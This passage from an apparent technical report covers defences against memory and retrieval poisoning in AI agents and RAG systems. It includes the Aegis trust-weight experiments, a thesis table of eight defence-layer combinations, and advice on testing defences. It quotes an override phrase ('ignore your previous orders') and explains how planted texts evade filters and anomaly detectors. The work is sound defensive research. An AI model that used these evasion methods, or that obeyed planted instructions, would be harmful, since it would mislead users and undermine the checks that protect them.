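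Aegis screened all 360 before storing them and rejected none. In a separate test, the same screening caught 83% of texts that had instructions for an AI hidden in ordinary content. An instruction such as "ignore your previous orders" has a recognisable form, but a wrong number of playlists looks like a correct one. Karunanidhi argues that no filter can identify such a claim from the text alone, which fits what Fahim and Hossain's theorem implies about matching features.

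The ranking was the remaining defence. It added up similarity to the question, trust in the channel through which the memory arrived, and some smaller terms:

score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust + other terms

Trust was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. An untrusted memory therefore lost 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points relative to one from the user's conversations, and could make up the difference if its similarity was 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 higher. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. Accuracy was 32% with this default setting, statistically no different from the 30% without it.

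Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, so that an untrusted memory needed an advantage of 0.54. Accuracy rose to 48%. Another test had no false memories, but the exchanges containing the correct answers came through untrusted channels. With the new weights, accuracy on those questions fell from 86% to 4%, because none of the necessary memories reached the model. The agent usually replied that it didn't know.

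A security team that ranked claims this way could miss the first report from an unknown researcher even though the graph had stored it. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight on trust is usable, but tested only two weights. A setting that required an advantage of 0.35 would have ranked genuine evidence above these false memories, but might have let more untrusted evidence through. An attacker could then write text that matched the question more closely.

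The paper instead proposes a quota that would limit how much of the retrieved material can come from untrusted channels without excluding those channels altogether. Nobody has tested the quota on Aegis. An attacker could presumably fill it with false memories, so a system might also need a limit for each source.

### Three layers in all eight combinations

A master's thesis by He, finished in November 2026, tested how layers affect one another. It covers UK building regulations, not security. The regulations suit this test because a stated minimum stair width is either right or wrong, and because amendments change them much as new advisories change a security graph.

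Text poisoning succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions and graph poisoning on 22, contrary to the thesis's prediction before the first attack that graph poisoning would do better. Text poisoning removed the correct value from about 60% of the answers, so the strict success rate understates the damage.

The defence had three layers:

- A manifest filter ranked text from unlisted files so low that it didn't reach the model.
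- A graph check compared relationships with a table of 145 authoritative values and removed any that contradicted it.
- An NLI check compared each sentence of an answer with the sources it cited. If it couldn't confirm a sentence, it replaced the answer with advice to consult the original document.

The thesis ran all eight combinations three times on the index that the graph attack had poisoned, using 72 targeted questions and 78 untouched ones. In this table, a refusal counts as a wrong answer:

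| Layers in use | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Untouched questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Manifest | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| NLI | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Manifest and graph | 2% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Manifest and NLI | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| Graph and NLI | 5% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
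| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

To pass, a defence had to cut attack success by at least half, and to 10% or less. Six of the seven defended combinations passed. The four of those that included the NLI check refused 69% to 80% of the targeted questions and answered 58 to 74 percentage points fewer of the untouched questions correctly. Combining all three layers gave the lowest attack success, but fewer than half as many correct answers to targeted questions as no defence.

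LightRAG cites whole files, so the software compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and withheld almost anything they didn't state literally. In the main run it never reported a contradiction, only sentences it couldn't confirm. An NLI check against the specific passage behind each sentence might do much better, so this result doesn't show that NLI checks are useless in general.

The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half the questions. The planted passages also altered the circumstances in which a rule applied rather than a number, and the table contained nothing to contradict such claims.

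The manifest filter did best, but it compares files with a list and doesn't evaluate their content. It caused no loss on the untouched questions because the listed files contained all the answers. It also caused no measurable loss on a clean copy of the index, although a variant that used a different search path through the graph lost 32 points.

To test how the filter treats genuine new documents, He indexed a 2026 amendment without listing it in the manifest and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 3 when the amendment was absent and 16 when the manifest listed it. The filter had blocked the amendment's own text, but its wording still reached the model through LightRAG's descriptions of entities and relationships, which none of the three layers checked.

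Planted claims got through the same way. Whenever an attack succeeded despite the manifest filter, the answer cited no planted passage. A team could close this gap by checking files before indexing them, but it would probably also lose genuine amendments until someone listed them. In threat intelligence, the equivalent loss would be the first report from an unlisted researcher.

The results also show that the benefits of separate layers cannot simply be added together. The manifest filter alone raised the share of targeted questions answered correctly by 44 points. With the NLI check already running, the filter added only 15 points, because the NLI check withheld many of the answers that the filter had made correct.

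Knowing about the defence did not help attackers against the three layers combined, but this is weak evidence that the defence is robust. The manifest filter removed every passage they planted, so the other two layers had nothing to catch. With only the NLI check running, the system answered so few questions that the test could hardly have detected an improvement in the attacks. The plan also called for attackers to revise their text after seeing the checker's verdicts, but they never got to do so.

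The model's confidence is a weak additional signal when the index is poisoned. In a separate run, the model rated its own answers from 1 to 5. Answers rated 5 were correct 91% of the time on the clean index but only 62% of the time on a poisoned one. The NLI model's confidence was even less useful without the manifest filter. It tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones because the planted passages supported the wrong answers.

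### Testing a defence

A security team can adapt this design to its own graph. It should first write down what counts as a pass, including limits on refusals and false holds as well as attack success. It should run the tests on an isolated copy of the graph so that the fabricated claims don't end up in the real one.

The genuine claims for the test can come from replaying the team's archive, as suggested earlier for trust scores. The team should count first reports from authors who were unknown at the time separately, because the rule could hold most of these reports even if its average false-hold rate is low.

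Fakes made by random replacement are too easy to catch. More realistic ones change a single version number, announce an invented update, come with several supporting posts or appear under a trusted publisher's account. Someone has to confirm that each is false. The test also needs enough fakes. If none of 60 gets through, the true rate at which fakes get through could still be about 5%, since the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of tests. By the same rule, showing a false-hold rate below 1% for first reports takes about 300 of them with no false holds.

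The next test uses an attacker who knows the defence. Developers sometimes report good results. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) found its RAGDefender system substantially more resilient than earlier defences when attackers used synonyms, restructured sentences and made their passages less alike. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that its filter remained highly effective after GPT-4 or human annotators rewrote the planted texts. But rewriting the fakes may leave intact the feature that a defence depends on, and TriShieldRAG failed once its developers removed that feature. A tester should therefore find out which check stops the most fakes, change the fakes until they pass it, and see whether anything else catches them.

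The tester should also vary the number of planted texts. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores of the passages a model is about to read. With one planted passage among five, two of the detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96. The detectors had learned what a normal set of scores looks like, and when almost all the passages were planted, their scores apparently looked normal.

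Three layers can be combined in eight ways, and five in 32. If there are too many combinations to test, the team can test no layers, all layers, each layer alone, and every set that leaves one out, which makes 12 combinations for five layers. This would reveal a layer that adds nothing or makes the others less effective, though not every interaction.

For each question, Dahal and Xiong compare four answers, generated from clean and poisoned data, each with the defence on and off. In one test of 100 questions, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others. The number of responses containing the attacker's answer stayed at 60, so reporting only the 20 prevented attacks would have been misleading.

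The scoring was also misleading because it counted any mention of the attacker's answer as a successful attack. When the researchers read the 40 responses that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 attacks the defence appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 it appeared to introduce. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. A language model that judged whether each response endorsed the claim counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. It left some responses undecided, so people should still check a sample. By the same measure, simply telling the answering model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

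The results belong together in one table, with a row for each combination of layers and at least these columns:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Fabricated claims that the graph accepts, and answers that endorse them |
| Refusals | Questions that the system declines to answer, with and without an attack |
| False holds | True claims that the rule delays or rejects, the length of the delay, and a separate figure for first reports |
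| Clean accuracy | Correct answers without an attack, with refusals counted as wrong |

Finally, the tester should search the graph's stored descriptions and summaries for each planted claim, and search again after withdrawing the report that contained it. In the building-regulations study, a search of the retrieved passages alone would have missed the claims that still reached the model.
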